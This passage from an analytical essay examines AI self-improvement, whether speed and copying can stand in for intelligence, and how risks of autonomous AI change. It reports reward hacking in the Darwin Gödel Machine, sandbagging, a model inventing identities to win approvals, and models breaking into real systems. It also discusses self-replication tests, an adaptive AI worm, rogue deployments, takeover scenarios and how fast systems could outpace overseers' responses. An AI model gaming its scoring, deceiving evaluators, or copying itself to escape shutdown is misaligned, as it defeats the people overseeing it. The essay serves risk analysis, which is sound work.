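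Such an acceleration could also be short. Suppose that training has two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on that step can save at most another $0.5 million. Progress then depends on the other step, which AI may not yet be able to improve. Some parts also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

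Progress might speed up only in fields where success is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Their model also includes a slower economic loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. That loop could continue even if AI systems never became good at choosing research questions.

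### Will the new version want the same things?

A person who takes a course expects to care about the same people afterwards, but an AI system that changes its weights or trains a successor has less reason to expect its goals to stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to keep its medicines in stock, and the system retrains itself to work faster. The new version might aim only to make the database show full stock. It could do that by editing the database, and patients would go without medicine.

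Wireheading is when a system changes itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals. Sotala's example is an upload who cannot bear the deaths of her friends and gives herself the delusion that they are still alive. The change is hard to reverse because she no longer sees anything to fix.

Something similar happened on a small scale with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sakana AI, a company involved in the project, reported that researchers had asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect such claims. Selecting versions by score is enough to favour one that interferes with the scoring, whether or not the agent wanted to deceive anyone.

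Sotala writes that a mind could guard against losing its goals by proving mathematically that a change will preserve them. Such proofs work for small programs with exact specifications, but a language model has no written list of goals for a proof to start from. Even the effects of a simple tool are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues note that a program for running tests may help one agent and confuse another.

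Logic also makes it hard for a system to approve its own successors. A system might want to approve any successor that acts only on what that successor can prove. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the system must trust that whatever those rules prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove this about its own rules in general. It can approve a successor that uses weaker rules, but then each generation would need weaker rules than the last. Researchers have proposed partial solutions, mostly for idealised agents.

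The other method is to make modified copies and test them thoroughly before replacing the original, but tests can miss rare failures. If a new version acts against the old goals once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Testing 30,000 tasks would raise the chance to about 95%, if the tests resemble the situations in which the failure occurs.

Small changes can also add up over many versions. If each version only has to behave much like the one before, the fiftieth may be very different from the first, even if no single change looked alarming. Comparing every version with the original would help, but only for goals that somebody has thought to test, and each change calls for new tests.

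Today, developers make these checks and decide whether to release a new model. If AI systems took over the design of their successors, they would face the same problem. Anthropic says that rare misalignment in today's models could grow as models build successors, until people lose control. It also suggests that sufficiently wise models might stop development if they could not solve the problem. A model that cares about its present goals would have a reason to stop, since it cannot read its successor's weights any better than its developers can.

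## Do speed and numbers add up to a better mind?

A company that cannot yet build a more intelligent model can still run its current one faster or run more copies of it. If enough speed or enough copies could substitute for greater intelligence, the company would need only more chips.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which covers the tasks it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do after building better tools or minds.

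Suppose a team consists of a million instances, each as capable as a good engineer. Designing 10,000 spare parts is within the team's direct reach, but a theory too deep for any engineer of that level is not. If the team spent some years on AI research and built a model that could find the theory, the theory would turn out to be within the team's indirect reach. Similarly, one brilliant mind cannot answer a million phone calls at once, but it might design cheap software that could.

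Bostrom's claim that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach holds only if the team is good enough at AI research to build a better mind. If that research needs an idea that no one on the team could have, adding members or speeding them up will not help.

Evolution is some evidence that the team would succeed. It produced human brains through variation and selection, with no understanding of minds, so a team that had some understanding should need fewer trials. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and the team would need chips, electricity and permission to use them. Two systems with equal indirect reach may therefore differ greatly in what they can do now.

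### Why speed is worth more than numbers

A mind that runs ten times as fast can do the work of ten ordinary minds by doing each of their jobs in turn, but ten ordinary minds cannot always do the work of the fast one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also spend time communicating. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. Human groups benefit from members who think differently, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

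Larger human populations also contain more people with rare talents. Bostrom's book imagines a "MegaEarth" with 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's caliber, assuming one per 10 billion, which implies a population of 7 quadrillion. But a million copies of one mediocre model include none of that caliber, because they all have the same weights.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader doubted that larger numbers help this much even among people. Europe had fewer than 200 million inhabitants in 1700 and still produced Newton. By the reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, because scientists can notice and pass on only so many discoveries. Others replied that the easy discoveries were made first. A graphene researcher described a simple early experiment that nobody can publish again, and later experiments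 that were each much harder than the one before. The count comes from lists of important advances, which may stay about the same length no matter how much science is done.

### The argument from animals

Bostrom begins his case for a difference in kind with the gap between people and other animals. A thousand chimpanzees thinking a thousand times faster would still not write a legal contract, because they lack the abilities that language requires. Similarly, an otherwise capable person may be unable to recognise a simple tune, which suggests that some abilities depend on specialised brain circuits and not on general intelligence alone.

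Human brains have only the circuits that evolution happened to give them. Other circuits, which no human has, might make it possible to do tasks that we cannot do at all. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are badly suited to it, and that even the greatest philosophers are barely able to do it.

The comparison with animals mixes the advantage of a better brain with that of knowledge inherited from earlier generations. Bostrom answers that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers still far outdo other animals. But those bands also learned their language and techniques from thousands of ancestors, so their success doesn't show what one human brain can do by itself.

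The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that greater intelligence must bring greater power. Bostrom compares the relation of a supercomputer to a person with that of a person to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Brains grew far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than afterwards, and the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power.

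The dispute is partly about how quickly returns to thinking grow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down a curve relating investment in thinking to its results, so that historical evidence could rule out some of them. The animal comparison supplies one very steep stretch of such a curve, but it doesn't show whether there is another above human intelligence.

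### Quality as speed under another name

A different argument holds that a better mind is only a faster one. In 1936, Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any calculation with definite steps. A person with enough paper and time can follow the same steps, and so could run any program by hand, including a superintelligent one, and get the same answers, just more slowly.

A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need almost 3,200 years to do the 100 billion operations that a model with 50 billion active weights performs to produce one token. A mind ten million times faster would still need nearly three hours for each token and about 11 weeks for a page.

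Speed helps even less when a mind uses a poor method. Suppose a puzzle involves 100 yes-or-no choices, and a mind knows only one method, which is to try all 2^100 combinations. At a billion combinations a second, this takes about 40 trillion years. Making the mind ten million times faster cuts that to 4 million years. Another mind, working at the original speed, might find a method that takes only 100^3 steps, or one million, and finish in a thousandth of a second.

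For this kind of search, the gain from extra speed is

additional choices it can handle in the same time = log₂(speed-up)

so a ten-million-fold speed-up lets the search handle only about 23 more choices. Some puzzles may have no short cut, in which case a better mind has little advantage either.

The person with the paper also needs the superintelligent program. Turing's result shows that a simple machine can run it, but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Trying every possible 1,000-bit program would take 2^1,000 trials, and real AI systems are far longer than 1,000 bits. The argument is right about what is possible with unlimited time, which no actual mind has.

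### Better equipment for the same mind

Another objection is that speed, memory and copying amount to better equipment for the same kind of thinking. A dragster is much faster than a bicycle, but both are wheeled vehicles. People who hold this view would call future AI systems "super-equipped" rather than superintelligent, though they accept that such systems could be dangerous.

The objection fits most of the standard advantages fairly well. Copying a mind or speeding it up gives it no new mental ability. But Bostrom's lists also include editing a mind and adding new modules to it, which could change how it thinks.

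According to one defence of the objection, this would make no difference. On this view, intelligence means resolving conflicts between incomplete information, limited resources and incompatible demands, and there are exactly eight ways to do so. Better machines could use them faster or more accurately but could never discover a ninth.

Sorting every kind of constraint and every kind of response is meant to show that there are only eight ways. This works only if the categories cover every possible case, and the main support offered for that is that nobody has described a ninth way. But a ninth way might exist that humans can't describe, just as a chimpanzee could not have described algebra, so the completeness of the list is closer to an assumption than a conclusion.

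Comparing people with chimpanzees raises a further difficulty. If chimpanzees have all eight ways of thinking, then minds with the same ways of thinking can differ as much as chimpanzees and people do, and another mind could surpass people by just as much. Similarly, engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, but a pocket calculator is still less capable than a datacenter. If chimpanzees lack some of the eight, then a species can be missing a way of thinking without knowing it, and people might be too.

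Another part of the same defence is that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner given enough time, so no intelligent result could be beyond human understanding. But a person can't use an explanation that takes 500 years to read. Understanding an idea is also much easier than having it. Each year, many students who would never have thought of relativity learn to follow it.

### Kasparov against the World

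A chess game offers a small test of whether many weaker minds can replace a stronger one. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the best player in the world, began an internet game against anyone who wanted to join. One side moved each day, and his opponents, the World Team, chose their moves by vote (Marko and Haworth, 1999, *The Kasparov-World Match*). Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move independently. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), Kasparov had apparently suggested using junior players.

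More than 50,000 people took part, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The average voter was not good at chess, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got up to 10% of the vote. The team played well because it organised its work. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American coach, collected suggestions and refutations from the discussion board into one tree of analysis. This reduced duplicate work and let voters see the case for each move. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, and the team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

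The team made its losing mistake on move 54, when it followed a recommendation from Krush and many members of the board to give up a pawn. It did not recognise that a queen move suggested by another coach, Étienne Bacrot, would have saved the draw.

Adding weaker players helped when someone sorted their ideas, but not enough to beat the best player. This was only one game, though, and it wasn't a clean test, because Kasparov had assistants and read the team's discussions during the game, and many team members used chess software.

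A similar game in 2025 ended differently, with Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, drawing against a team of 143,000 after six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). They played a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, gives a total of 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 for each of the 32 moves. On the fifth move the team came within 700 votes of losing a piece for nothing, but Carlsen said that later on "they didn't give me a single chance". The team had five coaches and organised its discussion around spotting disastrous moves before the vote.

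Neither game tested copies of a strong player. A team of 50,000 Kasparov copies would have had no beginners to outvote. Each copy could have studied a different line of play for a day and reported back, and together they would probably have played better than one Kasparov. A simple vote among them might have added little, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

### When more attempts can replace a better model

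With AI models, researchers can measure how many attempts by a weaker model equal one by a stronger model. Suppose a computer can check the answers reliably and the attempts are independent. If the weaker model solves a problem with probability p and the stronger one with probability q, the number of attempts that the weaker model needs is

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 18 attempts to match one attempt by a model that succeeds 60% of the time. If each of its attempts costs a fiftieth as much, the weaker model is still cheaper overall. At that same low price per attempt, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs 916 attempts and costs 18 times as much as the stronger one. A model that never succeeds cannot match the stronger one with any number of attempts.

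Experiments have found large gains of this kind. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an open model fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one worked for 56% of the bugs, compared with 43% for the best system of the time in a single attempt. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion weights could outscore one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems by searching through many partial solutions, with a separate model scoring them to guide the search.

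*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) compared models before and after training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. In these cases, the training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. This may not hold for the leading models of 2026, whose developers use far more of this training. Models can also reach correct mathematical answers by luck, which inflates the results when they get many attempts.

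The exchange works much less well on long tasks. Suppose the weaker model gets each step right 80% of the time and the stronger model 99%, and a computer can check only the final result.

| Steps in the task | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Attempts the weaker model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 3 |
| 20 | 82% | 1.2% | 147 |
| 60 | 55% | 0.00015% | About 517,000 |

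If a computer could check every step, the weaker model would need at most three tries at each, even in the 60-step task. So a weak model with good checks may be able to replace a strong one in programming, where tests can catch many errors along the way.

Reasoning for longer can also make a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which this happened, including simple counting questions with distracting details.

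Chess programs provide a longer record of how computing power improves the quality of play. A player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the time. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that the ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. The post presents this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

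The line is straight partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. The same record can therefore look like slow progress when measured in Elo and rapid progress when measured in odds.

### Minds that do not fit on one line

Yudkowsky's drawing put the mouse, the chimpanzee and Einstein on one line. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no such line exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to weight them.

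Suppose Einstein scores 9 out of 10 for insight into physics and 2 for knowledge of case law, while an AI system scores 7 and 9. If physics counts for 90% of the total, Einstein leads by 8.3 to 7.2. If the two count equally, the AI system leads by 8 to 5.5. Whether the system ranks above or below Einstein overall therefore depends on the weights someone chooses.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. The models that could recall a fact from half a million tokens but lost track of balls under cups are an example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against concluding too much from one such failure, because optical illusions fool people and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test is equally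 weak evidence about an AI system, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine.

On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly makes a related objection to ladders of intelligence. He prefers to draw evolution as a disc spreading outward from the earliest life, with every living species on the rim, because cockroaches and bacteria have been evolving for as long as people have. That is true, but it does not make them equal at any particular task, such as building computers, which only people do.

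Ranking minds on a single line also works in some cases. If one mind is better than another at everything, it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Bostrom defined superintelligence as exceeding people in virtually every domain, so a system that met his definition would rank above Einstein on almost any reasonable scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not show that such a system is impossible, but they think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely, and that AI systems will never go through a stage of being like humans overall.

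Running more copies would probably make the mixture more uneven, because extra attempts help most on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

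## How do the dangers of AI acting on its own change?

An AI system could be worse than people at many things and still cause harm that nobody intended. It might pursue a goal its developers did not mean to give it, or make a mistake that nobody catches in time. Someone who imagines a single genius will look mainly for unintended goals and expect a plan too clever for anyone to see through. Speed, copying and editing open other routes to harm, some of which need no plan.

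### Defeat by numbers

Bostrom's book describes an AI system with "cognitive superpowers", which could invent new weapons, manipulate people and break into software all over the world. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky accepts that such a system would be dangerous, but argues that humanity could also lose to AI systems no more intelligent than people. By losing, he means that the systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has six steps:

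1. Someone builds an AI system that can do roughly anything a person can do from a computer.
2. The hardware that trained it can then run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their number could grow into the billions.
4. Each copy has the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so together they could build an economy at least as large as the human one.
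5. The copies work together against people.
6. Humanity then faces an opponent with similar or greater numbers and resources, and could lose to it.

Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, even though they would have no bodies on Earth.

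He assumes the fifth step for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to later posts. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that hundreds of copies can cooperate without permission, but those agents were trying to pass a test, not to overthrow anyone.

Some readers object that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the systems' goals differ from people's and they are willing to coordinate with each other. But the objection is that systems built by rivals might not coordinate. His reply would be stronger if most of the world's AI systems were copies of a few models, or if separate models turned out to share unwanted goals as often as they share mistakes.

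He expects some warning signs before an attack but doubts they would be enough. In many revolutions, people go from grumbling to fighting quickly once they see that others will join them.

### How much a copy costs

The second step assumes that a trained model is cheap to run. Reasoning models weakened that assumption because they get their best results by writing very long chains of thought. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, cost roughly $3,000 a task at its highest setting. If the first human-level systems were that expensive, their owners could run far fewer of them.

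Karnofsky's estimate assumes 10^14 operations a second for each copy. If human-level work took 100 times as much computation, the number of copies would fall from 300 million to 3 million, still somewhat more than the number of people in the US armed forces. If it took 1,000 times as much, there would be 300,000 copies.

More recent costs are much lower, at least for some work. In the MirrorCode test, which Clark describes in his newsletter *Import AI*, a model has to rebuild a computer program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR, which created the test, think this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the model's work cost between 37 cents and $3.14 for each hour of human work it replaced.

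A task like this suits AI systems unusually well because the model can run the original program and compare the results. Even so, for 8 of the 25 programs, no model produced a perfect rebuild. Work that is harder to check could cost far more, and work that no model can do yet has no price to compare.

The objection would also eventually stop applying as costs fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the population of AI systems grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, if each copy cost 100 times as much, reaching Karnofsky's 300 million would take about 17 months longer.

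The third step has a different weakness. Clark reports an argument by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, that computing power will become more expensive as AI improves. If one H100 chip could run a software engineer of human ability, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages, about 15 times today's price. A copy that earned $250,000 and paid all of it in rent would have nothing left to buy more hardware. Copies acting on their own would bid against companies that use the same kinds of model legally. Patel expects high prices to last only until robots can build chips and their supplies cheaply, but Karnofsky's population would have to grow before then.

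### A month of thought in a day

A brilliant human conspirator has no more time to think than the police do, but a system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person can do a month's worth of thinking for each day its overseers take to respond.

| Time the overseers take | Thinking time at 30 times human speed |
|---|---|
| One hour | 30 hours |
| One day | 30 days |
| One week | 7 months |
| One month | 2.5 years |

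Even these figures understate the overseers' disadvantage, because overseers have to sleep. In one day, an AI running at 30 times human speed does 720 hours of thinking, or 18 forty-hour working weeks.

A thirtyfold speedup is only an example, but it is plausible for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the program in 14 hours, between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person working ordinary weekly hours.

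Overseers have to notice a problem, understand it, agree on what to do and then do it. The last step can be quick when someone is already watching. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test by the institute, a government body, in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software and invented identities to get people to approve its actions. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

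Finding a problem among millions of ordinary records would take a person a long time. After its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

A government would also have to decide whom to hold responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack, because other countries' responses depended on it. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state could start a second crisis while the agents kept operating.

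*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a scenario in which the past century's technology arrives in ten years, while people think at the same speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a far riskier course if they had had to decide even within 24 hours.

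### When a fast system has to wait

Speed gives a system no advantage while it waits for a payment to clear, a person to reply or a machine to finish a job. It can complete a plan before anyone stops it only if

thinking time / speed + waiting time < response time

where thinking time is how long a person would need. For example, a plan might take 30 days of human thought and two days of waiting. A system at 30 times human speed would need three days, and one at 300 times human speed would need a little over two. Overseers who respond within two days can stop both.

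The system can use its speed during the wait to prepare for several possible outcomes, but it cannot know which one has occurred until the wait is over. Delays that seem like a nuisance to ordinary users, such as a day's hold on large payments, may therefore give overseers more protection than a faster emergency team would.

The most worrying plans are those an AI could carry out entirely inside computers, where it may hardly have to wait. If it already had access, it could copy files, change passwords or attack another program in seconds.

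### Stopping one copy

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut defeats HAL by disconnecting its memory. Arresting a person also usually ends his plan, unless he has followers. But when an operator stops one instance of a copied model, the other instances keep running, and someone who finds the saved weights can start the model again.

Karnofsky agrees that people could hinder hostile AI systems by switching off servers, but he doesn't think this would be enough to stop them. The systems might persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or they might stay on their current servers and appear to be doing their normal work. He calls his account of how they might avoid shutdown speculative, and says the general danger doesn't depend on any one method.

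METR has examined the second possibility in real companies. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its staff test their best internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents the companies used internally could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the following months.

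The companies could remove private information from the report or withdraw without public notice. METR also said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the conclusion. It stands by its findings, but an investigator who did not need the companies' cooperation might have pressed harder.

### Can a model copy itself?

To survive outside its developer's control, a model would need to obtain its own weights, find hardware to run them on, start a copy and keep it running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, which tests simplified versions of these steps. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

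These percentages are averages over separate tasks, but a real attempt would have to complete every stage in sequence without being noticed. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time. The models were also better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at starting copies and keeping them running. The institute thought models would probably fail under real conditions. It had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to.

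In 2026, several groups tested longer parts of the sequence. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, instructed models to copy themselves to another computer on a test network, and some did. The group had left weaknesses for the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study, said a company with even moderate monitoring would be a much harder target.

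*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. Older worms can exploit only the weaknesses they were programmed to use, so fixing those weaknesses stops them. This worm used a language model to adapt to each computer it reached, and it spread across a test network. It ran the model on the computers it had taken over, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

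The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the model had no developer's control to escape from. People also designed the worm and gave it its purpose, so the study doesn't show that a model would start spreading without being told to.

In October, The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that Anthropic had tested whether small models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Some models did complete it when Anthropic removed some of the security. Anthropic said small models could spread without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

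Spreading like this would be slow. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's estimate of "a doubling time of days". If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. Defenders would have to remove more than a fifth of the copies every day to shrink the population. This differs from finding one escaped genius, because removing 99% of the copies would set the population back only about 20 days.

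Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Hindustan Times that a system spread across many devices may have "no single place to shut it down" (*Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end*). Other experts were less worried, arguing that models are too big to move around efficiently and could not get enough computing power to operate independently (The Indian Express, *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*). Some accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

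If a system did spread around the world, the remaining ways to stop it could do great damage. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: shutting down the whole internet, building specialised AI to hunt the rogue system, and destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion high above the Earth. The first and third would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to organise a response.

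### Large models are hard to hide

The most capable models need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone. A server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need at least two of these expensive servers to run at a useful speed. O'Reilly points out that sending even 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time a model moved would attract attention.

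Running a large population would be far harder to conceal. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. His 300 million copies would need about 30 million H100s, almost 18 times as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nobody could hide that many chips and their power supply.

A small escaped model could therefore run in many places but would have limited abilities, while a more capable leading model could run in few places that nobody watches. This makes the takeover argument less plausible for an escaped model than for one that stays where its owner installed it, because hundreds of millions of copies in company datacenters would already have the hardware, and their owners would be paying for it.

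The trade-off also becomes less severe over time. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models were only four to eight months behind the best private ones. Many open models are still large, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer weights. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a METR analysis found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of millions of people. That analysis concerns what could eventually happen, so it is consistent with METR's finding that the agents of early 2026 could manage only small rogue deployments.

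### One flaw in every instance

A human genius makes a mistake once, in one place, but the same flaw in a widely used model could affect every instance within an hour, even if no instance had a harmful goal.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to order medicines, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have one each year, and they can borrow supplies from their neighbours. The chance that more than 30 systems fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the systems share a flaw, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average is still ten failures a year, but when all the systems fail together, no hospital can borrow supplies from a neighbour.

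Something common to all the instances has to set off the failure. It might be an update the developer sends to every customer, a date the model misreads, or a false news story that many instances find in web searches.

The break-ins that Anthropic investigated had a shared cause of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. All four incidents happened in that company's tests. A security expert given the same false instructions might have made the same mistake, but in only one test at a time.

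Anthropic found no other incidents as serious as these four in the 481 million transcripts, a rate of about one in 120 million. That average is misleading because all four came from the same faulty set-up, which testing millions of ordinary conversations would never have revealed.

People can also suffer when every instance of an AI stops at once, because an outage can affect all its users, while a human companion's illness affects only the people who know her. The UK AI Security Institute studied an online forum for users of CharacterAI, a service that offers AI companions. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the number rose more than thirtyfold. Many users described anxiety or lost sleep.

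A flaw in a model won't necessarily make every instance fail, because companies use different versions, give them different instructions and connect them to different tools. The risk is greatest when many organisations rely on the same model for the same job and have dismissed the people who used to do it.

### Tests of a system that has changed

Safety test results for an AI system may no longer apply once the system changes. A developer can change it overnight, and a system with enough access can change itself. A driving test, by comparison, remains useful for years because a driver's abilities usually change slowly.

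This may happen without any change to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute compared models with only basic tools to the same models running in the best software outside developers had built for them. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate on a programming test by almost 40%. New models with basic tools usually failed to match the previous generation's best agents. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because the best agents were close to the top of the scale or because developers had not had time to build better software for the newest models.

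A model may gain abilities from someone else's code months after its release, so an evaluator who tests it on release day may miss them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can write that code itself, which makes the problem harder.

Testing every version would be impractical. If a company has three models, 50 sets of tools and 1,000 sets of instructions from customers, there are 150,000 combinations. At an hour each, one tester working full time would need about 75 years. Evaluators have to test a few combinations and hope the rest behave similarly.

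Tests can also be misleading when nothing has changed. The institute found that models could deliberately do worse on a test when told to, which evaluators call sandbagging. It looked for signs of unprompted sandbagging in more than 2,700 records of its tests and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. A model could also have hidden sandbagging from the institute's monitoring.

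Anthropic said that a jump in ability, a new way of reasoning or wider use of autonomous agents could invalidate its assessment of the risks, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

METR tries to deal with this by assessing each company at regular intervals instead of each model when it goes on sale. Its assessments include the models that companies use internally. But the first one ended in mid-March 2026, almost four months before the Hugging Face attack. Regular inspections work well only if they happen more often than the systems change in important ways.

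### Dangers that need experiments or insight

Copying and speed make much less difference to a danger that depends on slow physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments can be slow or expensive. If a new weapon needed ten three-month rounds of testing, each based on the results of the last, a million copies of an AI would still need two and a half years. Better simulations might replace some rounds, and with enough laboratories the copies could test many designs in each round.

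AI systems are also becoming faster at some of the work around experiments. Clark describes a set of tasks with a four-legged robot that took people 181 minutes in August 2025, even with help from Claude. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one of them on its own in under ten minutes. This could shorten the time between experiments, but not the time a cell culture takes to grow.

Other dangers depend on one rare insight, such as a mathematical discovery that breaks a widely used encryption method. More copies help only if at least one of them might have that insight. According to Clark, the agents in the trial with two unpublished research papers settled on a narrow approach early and struggled to drop it when it failed. More agents with the same habit might all get stuck on the same approach.

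As evidence on the other side, Clark reports that OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, including one in cryptography. Mathematicians had already stated the problems, and proofs are easier to check than most ideas, so this is weak evidence that AI systems can find important questions for themselves. But it does suggest that machines can reach some insights that are rare among people. For dangers of this kind, the depth of a single mind matters most, and the human-genius picture remains a good guide.

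### The lone mind in hiding

Thinking of AI as software makes it less plausible that a brilliant machine could escape to an ordinary computer and plan in secret for years, as in films. A leading language model could not load its weights on such a computer. If the escaped system switched to a smaller model, it would lose much of the intelligence that made it frightening. It could spread to more computers to make up for this, but every new copy would give someone another chance to notice it.

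Karnofsky considers a case that starts with only one AI system. If people were cautious and ran very few human-level AI systems, most of the world's computing power would be available for other uses. Shulman describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI system that got access to some of this computing power could make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more computers, perhaps through people who appeared to be running an investment firm.

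In this scenario the system is dangerous because it multiplies, so it would soon grow large. It would need customers, bank accounts and a growing supply of chips, and getting each of these would put it in contact with people who keep records. It would also have to pass identity checks, which are among the tasks in RepliBench. Investigators might miss it if they looked only for one extraordinary mind, but they could look for a firm with hardly any staff that buys large amounts of computing power.

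## How do theft, misuse and the concentration of power change?

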